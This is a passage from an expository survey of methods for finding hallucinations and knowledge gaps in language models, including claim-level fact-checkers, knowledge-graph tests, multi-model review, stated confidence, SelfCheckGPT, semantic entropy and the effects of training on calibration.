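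SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google instead of Wikipedia as its source of evidence. As Bang and colleagues describe it, GPT-3.5 splits the answer into facts and checks them against search results, so the evidence can be more recent than any fixed source. SAFE also drops irrelevant claims and rewrites vague ones to make sense on their own, for example by replacing "he" with a name.

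FActScore has a loophole, since a model can score well by writing very little. The score used with SAFE closes it by adding a form of recall. If a text has T claims, of which S are supported, and readers would like about K supported claims, then

precision P = S/T

recall R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

A biography with two claims, both correct, has a precision of 100%. With K = 20, its recall is only 10%, and its F1@K is 18%.

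When a model splits a text into claims, the claims are mostly faithful to the text. Two researchers read 410 extracted claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) and found that only one misrepresented the original text, while 13 made no sense without their context. However, the list of claims can change from one run to the next. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore, a 2024 checker that extracts only verifiable claims, twice on the same responses, and it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them.

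### A biography with twenty claims

Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims. The checker finds supporting evidence for 14, contradicting evidence for 2, and no evidence either way for the other 4. The score depends on how those four claims are counted.

| Claims without evidence | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 14/20 | 70% |
| Left out | 14/16 | 87.5% |
| Count as true | 18/20 | 90% |

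FActScore and VeriScore both use the strictest rule, which counts six errors in this biography. If the four claims turn out to be true, the biography has only two errors.

How strongly a lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on the claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For example, Perplexity wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023, but the right year was 2020. Another seven were unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention something. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. That omission is fairly good evidence against the claim, because encyclopedias usually list casts. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which an encyclopedia could easily leave out even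 if it were true.

Ideally, checkers would distinguish "contradicted" from "without evidence", but current ones struggle to do so. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared checkers on 2,468 sentences using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label. VeriScore reached 74% when separating supported sentences from the rest, where guessing gives 50%, and 52% with all three labels, where guessing gives 33%. Their own system, ElementCheck, scored 74% and 57% on the same two tasks.

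The score also depends on the total number of claims. If the model adds ten easy, true claims to the biography, the strictest score rises from 70% to 24/30, or 80%, even though every error remains. Amatya and colleagues found true but off-topic claims in about two fifths of the long responses they tested. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

### Faster and more accurate checkers

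Checking claims one by one can take more than 100 seconds per response, according to Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) in *VeriFastScore*. They trained one model to split a response into claims and judge them all together, which was 6.6 times faster. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for whole models.

Other methods reduce the work by checking several claims together. ElementCheck judges most sentences as a whole. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects, and checks the connections separately only if the map is long or falls into unconnected parts. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to group related claims and search only when it is uncertain about a group. EAVer made about three searches per response, compared with 107 for SAFE. On a test labeled by people, it also had the highest macro-F1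 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims), at 74% to SAFE's 62%.

The most accurate checker of these, at least on specialist material, is DeepFact-Eval. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built it for research reports written by AI systems, where the evidence for a claim may be spread over several papers. For each claim it does the following:

1. Read the whole report to work out what the claim means.
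2. Write several search queries, then find and summarize documents.
3. Ask detailed follow-up questions about each document.
4. Give a verdict with reasons, or search again if the evidence is insufficient and the budget allows.

They tested it on 621 claims from reports in five fields. All the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1, except in the last row.

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
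|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | Not given |

The published figures imply that about 61% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have been more accurate than VeriScore, SAFE or FIRE. These older checkers were designed for simple facts and compare claims with short search snippets, which seldom contain enough information to confirm or refute a technical claim.

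DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat inflated. Experts labeled the claims, then revised their labels after reading the verdicts and reasons of AI checkers, including DeepFact-Eval. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can tune a benchmark to a checker's way of reasoning. On two outside datasets, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, DeepFact-Eval matched the existing labels on 84.6% and 82.0% of claims. Its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% and 93.0% after Huang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, but reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal cases where the checker and the label are both wrong.

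At $1.16 per claim, the biography with 20 claims would cost about $23 to check. Checking ten claims at a time would cut this to about $4, roughly what Min and colleagues paid people to check a biography in 2023. Simpler checks are cheaper but still cost far more than writing the text. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), cheap models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost on average.

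### Checking against a knowledge graph

A checker that starts from the model's text can only find errors in that text. A program can instead start from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as (Robin Williams, place of birth, Chicago), and turn the triples into questions.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests models' knowledge against Wikidata, a public knowledge graph of about 118 million entities. It picks an entity at random, favoring less common types, and selects three facts about it, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. It then asks the model for a 200-word overview of the entity that includes those facts, and checks the response in two stages.

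In the first stage, a small language model identifies abstentions. The program then scores the remaining answers against the entity's Wikipedia description, giving 70% of the weight to similarity of meaning and 30% to shared words. An answer that scores below a threshold counts as a hallucination about the whole entity. In the second stage, the program turns each triple into a sentence and checks whether the answer states it. A small model trained to recognize when one text implies another makes the first check. If it finds no match, a language model checks again, and a further call resolves any contradiction between the two. The first stage agreed with human judges 79% of the time and the second 88%.

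The two stages give two hallucination rates:

breadth rate = answers that fail the first stage / answers that are not abstentions

depth rate = facts that fail the second stage / facts checked

Models with 8 to 32 billion weights had an average breadth rate of 55%, compared with 12% for large proprietary models. The depth rate fell less, from about 52% to 27%. The large models usually identified what they were being asked about, but about 40% of their answers that reached the second stage got one of the three facts wrong.

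The program also counts a fact as wrong if the answer leaves it out. An answer that omits Williams's children makes no false statement, so the depth rate overstates hallucination. Still, leaving out a fact that the question explicitly asks for is some evidence that the model doesn't know it.

The overall accuracy score also needs careful interpretation because abstentions earn partial credit. Each answer can earn three points and an abstention earns one, so a model that declined every question would score about 33%, more than any of the five smallest models in the test. GPT-5 scored highest, at 65.6% after an adjustment for difficulty.

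Robertson and colleagues point out that Wikidata also covers some topics, cultures and languages much better than others. A program can't generate questions about facts that Wikidata doesn't contain, so it can miss gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Other models as witnesses

When no document is available, other language models can serve as outside evidence. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to use them.

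In Cooperate, the model answers a question and other models write reviews of the answer. A judge model reads the reviews and decides whether to accept the answer or abstain. In an intrinsic version, the same model writes background passages on factual information, common sense and mathematics, then writes three reviews of its own answer.

In Compete, other models try to talk the model out of its answer:

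1. The model answers the question.
2. Other models propose three different answers, each with a passage arguing for it.
3. The model answers the question again after reading each passage.
4. If it changes its answer in most of the three cases, it should abstain.

Feng and colleagues compared both methods with 11 existing ones, using Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured reliable accuracy, the share of answered questions that the model gets right. Either Cooperate or Compete had the best result in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, beating the strongest existing method by an average of 10.1%.

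However, a method can raise its reliable accuracy by abstaining more often. With ChatGPT on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Compete's reliable accuracy was 94.7%. The published figures imply that it accepted answers to only about a third of the questions and rejected more than half of ChatGPT's correct answers. Compete made the right decision, accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, for 60.2% of the questions. A simpler method, which abstains when five sampled answers disagree too much, made the right decision for 74.3%.

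Compete measures how easily other models can sway a model, which can differ from what the model knows. A model may abandon a correct answer after reading a persuasive passage, or keep a false one that it holds firmly. The reviews in Cooperate can correct a false belief, but only if at least one reviewer has the right information and the judge accepts it. With three reviews per question on MMLU, the judge followed the majority 84.2% of the time. Feng and colleagues read ten of the cases in which it followed the minority, and found that the minority review had contributed new information in eight.

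Stronger models have not solved this. When Zheng and colleagues had models check claims from memory, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in one dataset and 69% in another. It still had a better macro-F1 than SAFE on both, so a strong model using only its memory can check claims better than a weak model with a search engine. But a model that accepts so many unsupported claims is of limited use for finding gaps in knowledge.

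More recent systems tend to give the other models text to read. In *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), three models from different companies read a source document and answer questions about whether it supports a claim. The system counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, it reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, matching the best single checker on the public leaderboard. It beat two of its three models used alone, by 1.7 and 2.2 percentage points. That is a modest gain for running three models, though the system also records the evidence behind each verdict.

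Huang and colleagues tried something similar with AI agents that could search. One agent checked a claim, and another compared that verdict with its own before making the final decision. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the first agent alone. Accuracy was similar whether the stronger or the weaker agent made the final decision, which suggests that the benefit came from combining their evidence.

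### Where the evidence fails

The most obvious weakness is that the source may be incomplete. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. *FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia in a SAFE-style check made very little difference, citing correlations with SAFE's counts of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. But correlations can stay high even if every score falls by 20 points, so the two findings are compatible. The size of the scores matters for finding gaps in a model's knowledge, because each claim that the source doesn't cover may be mistaken for a gap.

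Sources can also be out of date or wrong. A page from 2023 would support the answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. Live search mostly solves the problem of outdated sources, and comparing old and new sources can explain the error. If a source from before the model's training cutoff supports the answer and a current one contradicts it, the model probably learned the fact correctly and the world has changed since. Mistakes in a source are harder to handle. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page whose text credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with various awards for one film, but whose table listed only one award.

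Huang and colleagues found that older checkers often label a claim unsupported when they haven't found the evidence, which is why VeriScore and SAFE accepted so few of the supported claims in the team's test. Fetching more material doesn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues gave a checker 20 search results instead of 10, its balanced accuracy fell from 55% to 54%, and with passages from full web pages it fell to 51%. A second search aimed at the unresolved part of a sentence raised it to 70%.

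Even with the right evidence, the judge can make mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had two members of their team label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two labelers agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. At that rate, about four of the six rejected claims in the biography would be unsupported, and the other two would be false alarms. Zheng and colleagues found errors in the other direction, with VeriScore accepting half of the unsupported claims in their human-labeled test. A checker's error rate seems to depend heavily on the claims and on who labels them, so anyone who uses one to find gaps in a model's knowledge should first check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

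Human fact-checking is also imperfect. In *NewsBench* (2026), agreement among experts checking claims about current news was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. They found that the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of these cases. One of these claims was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

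Huang and colleagues also hid test claims among the research claims that their experts had to check. Most of the test claims were sentences in which the researchers had inserted an error. PhD-level specialists working alone judged only 60.8% of them correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts from increasingly capable AI checkers, the specialists judged 90.9% correctly.

Errors that all the checkers share are the hardest to catch. In the first of those rounds, the expert and the AI checker were both wrong about 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the review corrected none of them. Using models from different companies may help, but those models learn from much of the same text. Checking claims against documents is a better safeguard, unless the error came from the documents.

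### A true answer is not always a known fact

Even a perfect checker would only show whether the answer is true, and one answer is weak evidence of what the model can reliably produce.

| | Model can reliably give the fact | Model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Known fact | Lucky guess |
| Answer is wrong | Slip | Gap |
| Model declines | Known fact withheld | Gap admitted |

Fact checking can show whether a model's answer is correct, but not whether the model has the relevant knowledge. FAITH, a training method that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, similarly distinguishes having knowledge from giving an answer that reflects it. It uses an intrinsic signal, the agreement among repeated answers, to estimate whether the model has the knowledge.

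Lucky guesses are common in multiple-choice tests. Suppose that a model gets 70% of a set of four-option questions right, and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know. If k is the share that it knows, then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.70

which gives k = 0.60. The model knows 60% of the answers, and one in seven of its correct answers is luck. Feng and colleagues nevertheless take a single multiple-choice answer as the ground truth for whether a model "knows" something. They defend this on practical grounds. A model could be said to lack a fact because it was missing from the training data, because the weights don't hold it, or because the output is wrong, and they chose the output because that is what affects users. This is reasonable for deciding when to abstain, but less so for mapping what a model knows.

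Random guesses are rarely right in free text, but vague claims often are. A model trained on no text about an actress can write that she "appeared in several films" and be right. A checker will count that claim as supported, just as it would a correct date of birth.

Conversely, a model may give a wrong answer even though it has stored the fact. The phrasing of the question can cause this, as with the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In longer texts, one mistake can cause others. Min and colleagues found that claims became less accurate toward the end of a biography. They suggest this is partly because the most familiar facts tend to come first, and partly because early errors affect what follows. If a biography begins by confusing two people with the same name, every later claim may be false, even if the model could answer a direct question about each person.

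When a system can search the web, as Perplexity can, its correct claims may come from a web page rather than the model's weights. Measuring what the model itself knows therefore requires turning off search.

To find out whether a failed claim reflects a knowledge gap, a researcher therefore has to test the fact again. For the claim about Teixeira, the researcher could turn off the model's search and ask in several ways when he became an American citizen. If most of the answers are 2020, the date in the biography was a slip. If none are, the model probably has a gap. Supported claims would need the same test to expose lucky guesses. Testing all the claims in a 20-claim biography, with eight answers per claim, would require 160 more answers, so it makes sense to begin with the two claims that the evidence contradicts.

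## What do a model's answers and stated confidence reveal?

Asking a model the same question several times can expose a gap in its knowledge even when nobody has a reference answer. If it gives three different years for Teixeira's citizenship, at least two of them are wrong. A detector can also use the probabilities behind a single answer, or ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. None of these methods requires reading hidden states. Some need only the model's text, so they work on commercial models whose developers keep the weights secret.

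### The probability of an answer

The product of an answer's token probabilities is its sequence probability, the chance that sampling would produce exactly that answer. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8,

sequence probability = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

Long answers have low sequence probabilities even if every token is a likely one. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the N tokens:

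perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability of token i. It is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and grows as the probabilities fall. In the example it is 1.41.

Predictive entropy describes all the answers that the model could have given to a question x:

PE(x) = −Σ P(y|x) ln P(y|x)

The sum runs over every possible answer y. Nobody can list them all, so researchers estimate the entropy from a sample.

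Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain why such probabilities might reveal a gap in a model's knowledge. A model has probably read enough about Messi to give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", it may spread its probability over many professions, and the one it picks is likely to be wrong. But many people share that name, so even a model that knew about all of them would spread its probability over many professions.

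Different wordings of the same answer also divide its probability. A model that answered "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" equally often would give each wording a probability of at most 1/3, even though it always named Paris. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

### Asking the model whether it knows

Researchers can also ask the model to judge an answer instead of measuring the answer's probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tests two forms of this on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights.

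P(True) is about a particular answer:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

Without examples, the models gave most answers a P(True) close to 50%. Twenty solved examples made the judgments much better calibrated, so answers with a P(True) of 80%, for instance, were right about 80% of the time. Showing the model some of its other answers also helped on short questions. One prompt listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington as possible answers to who was the third US president, then asked whether Monroe was right. For the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general.

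However, models tend to find their own answers plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than their own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as theirs than when the user supplies it.

P(IK), short for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model and trained it to make this estimate. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The table gives the largest model's AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training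 on the first four kinds of task together.

| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) works well on the kind of question it was trained on, and much less reliably elsewhere. Its verdict is intrinsic, but the training needs reference answers. It also partly measures how hard a question is for any model. When two models with different training data each learned to predict P(IK), they were only somewhat better at predicting their own results than the other model's. (Internal Confidence, a later method, reads a similar self-assessment from a model's inner layers.)

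Without special training, current models are often poor at such predictions. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, from the description alone, their chance of completing command-line tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. The gap grew by two or three points on a harder set of tasks.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10% of the conjectures. Selecting problems with high estimates favors overestimates, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random set of conjectures. Still, even the 50% minimum was almost five times the actual success rate.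 Both studies test problem solving, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can predict which facts it will recall.

### Confidence in words

The easiest method is to ask the model to state a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. How well this works depends heavily on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on questions that required finding evidence as well as knowing facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was right about 82% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 98. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

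Not all models are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the squared error of their stated probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score and was underconfident on all four types of question. Two models beat the human tester, several did worse than a calibrated guesser would, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for detection. A model that gives every answer 82% confidence and is right 82% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every question gets the same score. A model that gives its right answers 99% and its wrong answers 95% is badly calibrated, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence is too high, and almost all its scores fall between 90 and 100, which leaves little room to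 separate right answers from wrong ones.

Thinking before answering seems to improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found better calibration in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of thinking, so the gain seems to come from the thinking itself. The benefit is less certain on short factual questions, where *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and ordinary ones, perhaps because recalling a fact takes few steps.

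### SelfCheckGPT

The remaining methods look for disagreement among several answers. The learning system of Ferdinan and colleagues used SelfCheckGPT for this, but Manakul and colleagues had designed it for longer texts. The model writes a passage, then 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. A program compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 samples, in one of five ways:

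- **BERTScore:** how similar in meaning the sentence is to the closest sentence in the sample.
- **Question answering:** whether multiple-choice questions based on the sentence get the same answers from the sample.
- **Word counts:** how rare the sentence's rarest word is across all the samples.
- **Inference:** how likely it is that the sample contradicts the sentence, according to a small model trained to detect contradictions.
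- **Prompt:** whether a language model, asked directly, says that the sample supports the sentence.

In the last version, "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If five of the 20 samples support a sentence and the other 15 do not, the sentence scores 0.75.

In the original 2023 test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and people labeled all 1,908 sentences, 73% of which contained errors. The results are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarize a detector's precision at every level of recall. Chance level on this measure is the share of positive cases, so it is 73% for detecting sentences with errors.

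| Method | Finding sentences with errors | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| Average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Lowest token probability | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Inference | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The prompt version beat GPT-3's own token probabilities while using only text. But some passages were entirely made up, which made them easier to catch. When Manakul and colleagues removed these and looked only for serious errors, the prompt version scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for chance.

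The method also takes a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one took 20 extra passages and 160 comparisons. Using four extra passages instead of 20 only lowered the correlation between the detector's scores and human scores for whole passages from 0.78 to 0.76. ChatGPT made the comparisons and could have used its own knowledge of the people described. This probably had little effect, since the correlation was still 0.73 when GPT-3 made the comparisons.

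### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy, introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), solves the problem of the three ways to say "Paris" by grouping answers with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the best-known version:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, in the context of the question. A language model decides this.
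3. Estimate the probability P(C) of each group C, and compute the entropy of the groups.

The formula is

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where the sum runs over the groups. The full version calculates P(C) from token probabilities. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group, needs only text, and performs about as well.

Suppose that a model answers ten times when asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does. Five answers say "journalist", three say "film director" and two say "actor". Then

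SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. With ten samples, entropy is highest when every answer has a different meaning, at ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Now suppose that all ten answers say "film director". There is only one group, with a probability of 1, so

SE = −1 × ln 1 = 0

Ten answers of "journalist" would also give 0. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten correct ones.

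Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models, all now outdated, and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple math. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every family and size of model. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

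Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This gave a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

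### Rewording the question

A model may repeat an answer because of the way the question is phrased. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, therefore vary the question instead of the random draw:

1. The model rewords the question ten times and discards any version that has a different meaning.
2. It answers each version with greedy decoding, so that differences come from the wording and not from chance.
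3. It sorts the answers into groups that agree, and a program computes the entropy of the groups.
4. If token probabilities are available, the program also measures how unusual the question's wording is for the model, as −log P(question).

ChatGPT named Ravi Shankar Sharma when asked who had "written the lyrics" to an Indian patriotic song, but Pyarelal Santoshi when asked who "is the lyricist". The correct answer is Vanshidhar Shukla.

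Zhao and colleagues compared this with agreement among ten ordinary samples. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve on two sets of factual questions, FaVIQ and ComQA. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers omitted the fourth step.

| Model | FaVIQ, samples | FaVIQ, rewordings | ComQA, samples | ComQA, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57.1 | 59.7 | 31.8 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4 | 51.3 | 56.3 | 37.3 | 59.0 |
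| Vicuna 13B | 24.4 | 39.5 | 50.8 | 67.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 39.8 | 65.3 | 52.4 |

Rewording was better for three of the models, though each set had only 200 test questions, so the smallest differences may be noise. For Llama 2, ordinary sampling was much better on both sets. Vicuna, which has the same number of weights, showed the opposite pattern, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

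Researchers disagree about what conflicting answers to reworded questions mean. Zhao and colleagues take them as a sign that the model doesn't know. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) classifies them as ambiguity in the input, and measures knowledge gaps separately by comparing answers from different versions of the model's weights. *HACK* (2025) points out that a model can answer some wordings of a question correctly and others incorrectly, in which case it must have stored something. If a knowledge gap is a fact that a model can't give reliably, conflicting answers are evidence of one, but they don't reveal whether the fact is missing or just hard to recall.

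### How training changes the signal

All the sampling methods depend on how much a model's answers vary, and training after the next-word stage changes this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Almost all the base models (those with only next-word training), including the smallest, were well calibrated on both trivia and math when they answered directly.

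The likely explanation is that next-word training rewards calibration. Suppose that on certain questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. The model could predict its training text better by giving that answer less probability. If this adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help. They assume, without a full proof, that training makes the easy ones. An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. That is plausible for the capital of France, but not for a math problem that takes a page of working. As the researchers predicted, base models lost their calibration on math when they reasoned step by step. On easy word problems the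 models became underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a small share of their answers.

Further training on people's preferences often damages a model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version that had learned to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, was much less well calibrated. Such training rewards a model for giving the preferred answer, not for matching its probabilities to the facts. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive to rewording than the base version.

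Some of this damage is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of a model trained on human feedback on three tests by raising its temperature to 2.5. Changing the temperature alone doesn't change how the model ranks possible next tokens. But a detector that counts samples can lose information if the probabilities become too extreme. Answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 will both usually come up ten times out of ten, so counting can't distinguish them.

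The most detailed evidence on reasoning models comes from Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three mid-sized open models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple choice, and compared stated confidence, agreement with the most common answer, and the average of the two. The table gives the AUROC for each.

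| Signal | Answers sampled | Math | Other science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Stated confidence beat agreement on average, but on law questions its AUROC was 0.59 with eight samples, compared with 0.67 for agreement. Both signals worked best in math, where developers concentrate this kind of training. In history, which is probably closer to factual recall, the AUROC reached only 0.716 even with both signals and eight samples.

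### Does a model without knowledge waver?

Sampling methods assume that a model without the relevant knowledge will give varying answers. This assumption is reasonable when the model has never learned a fact and many answers are equally plausible, as with Adam Kalai's birthday. The calibration of base models also supports it, since the less often their samples agree on an answer, the less often that answer is right. The assumption applies to facts that the model should know from training. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested six open models in *The Map of Misbelief* and found that semantic entropy was effective for detecting errors about such facts, but generally not for detecting answers that conflict with a text supplied in the prompt.

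The assumption fails when the model has learned an error. Suppose it puts 95% of its probability on Tokyo, a wrong answer, as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. All ten sampled answers will be Tokyo about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If one of the ten differs, the semantic entropy is still only 0.33 nats. Even perfect calibration wouldn't prevent this, because a calibrated model is wrong on 5% of the questions where it is 95% confident. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim only to catch errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

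In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors could separate such errors from correct answers, and ran the same test on all other errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. The AUROC ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
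|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |

The scores for semantic entropy partly follow from the definition of a self-consistent error. An error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree, so its semantic entropy must be as low as that of any correct answer. The result for P(True) is more informative. P(True) also performed worse, but usually stayed above chance, so asking a model about an answer can reveal uncertainty that repeating the question doesn't.

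*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong, though with only five samples per question. Tan and colleagues found that as Qwen and Llama models grew to around 70 billion weights, self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples, stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, while other errors became much rarer. If this pattern continues in larger models, sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. Tan and colleagues used a low sampling temperature of 0.5, which probably made the samples agree more than they would have at the usual 1.

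Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. Rewording the question might expose some of these errors, because a different phrasing could bring out the stored fact. It is unlikely to help with the Tokyo example, where the model has nothing newer to recall. Consulting another model might help, because models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. However, relying on a second model's knowledge makes the method extrinsic.

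### When knowledge looks like ignorance

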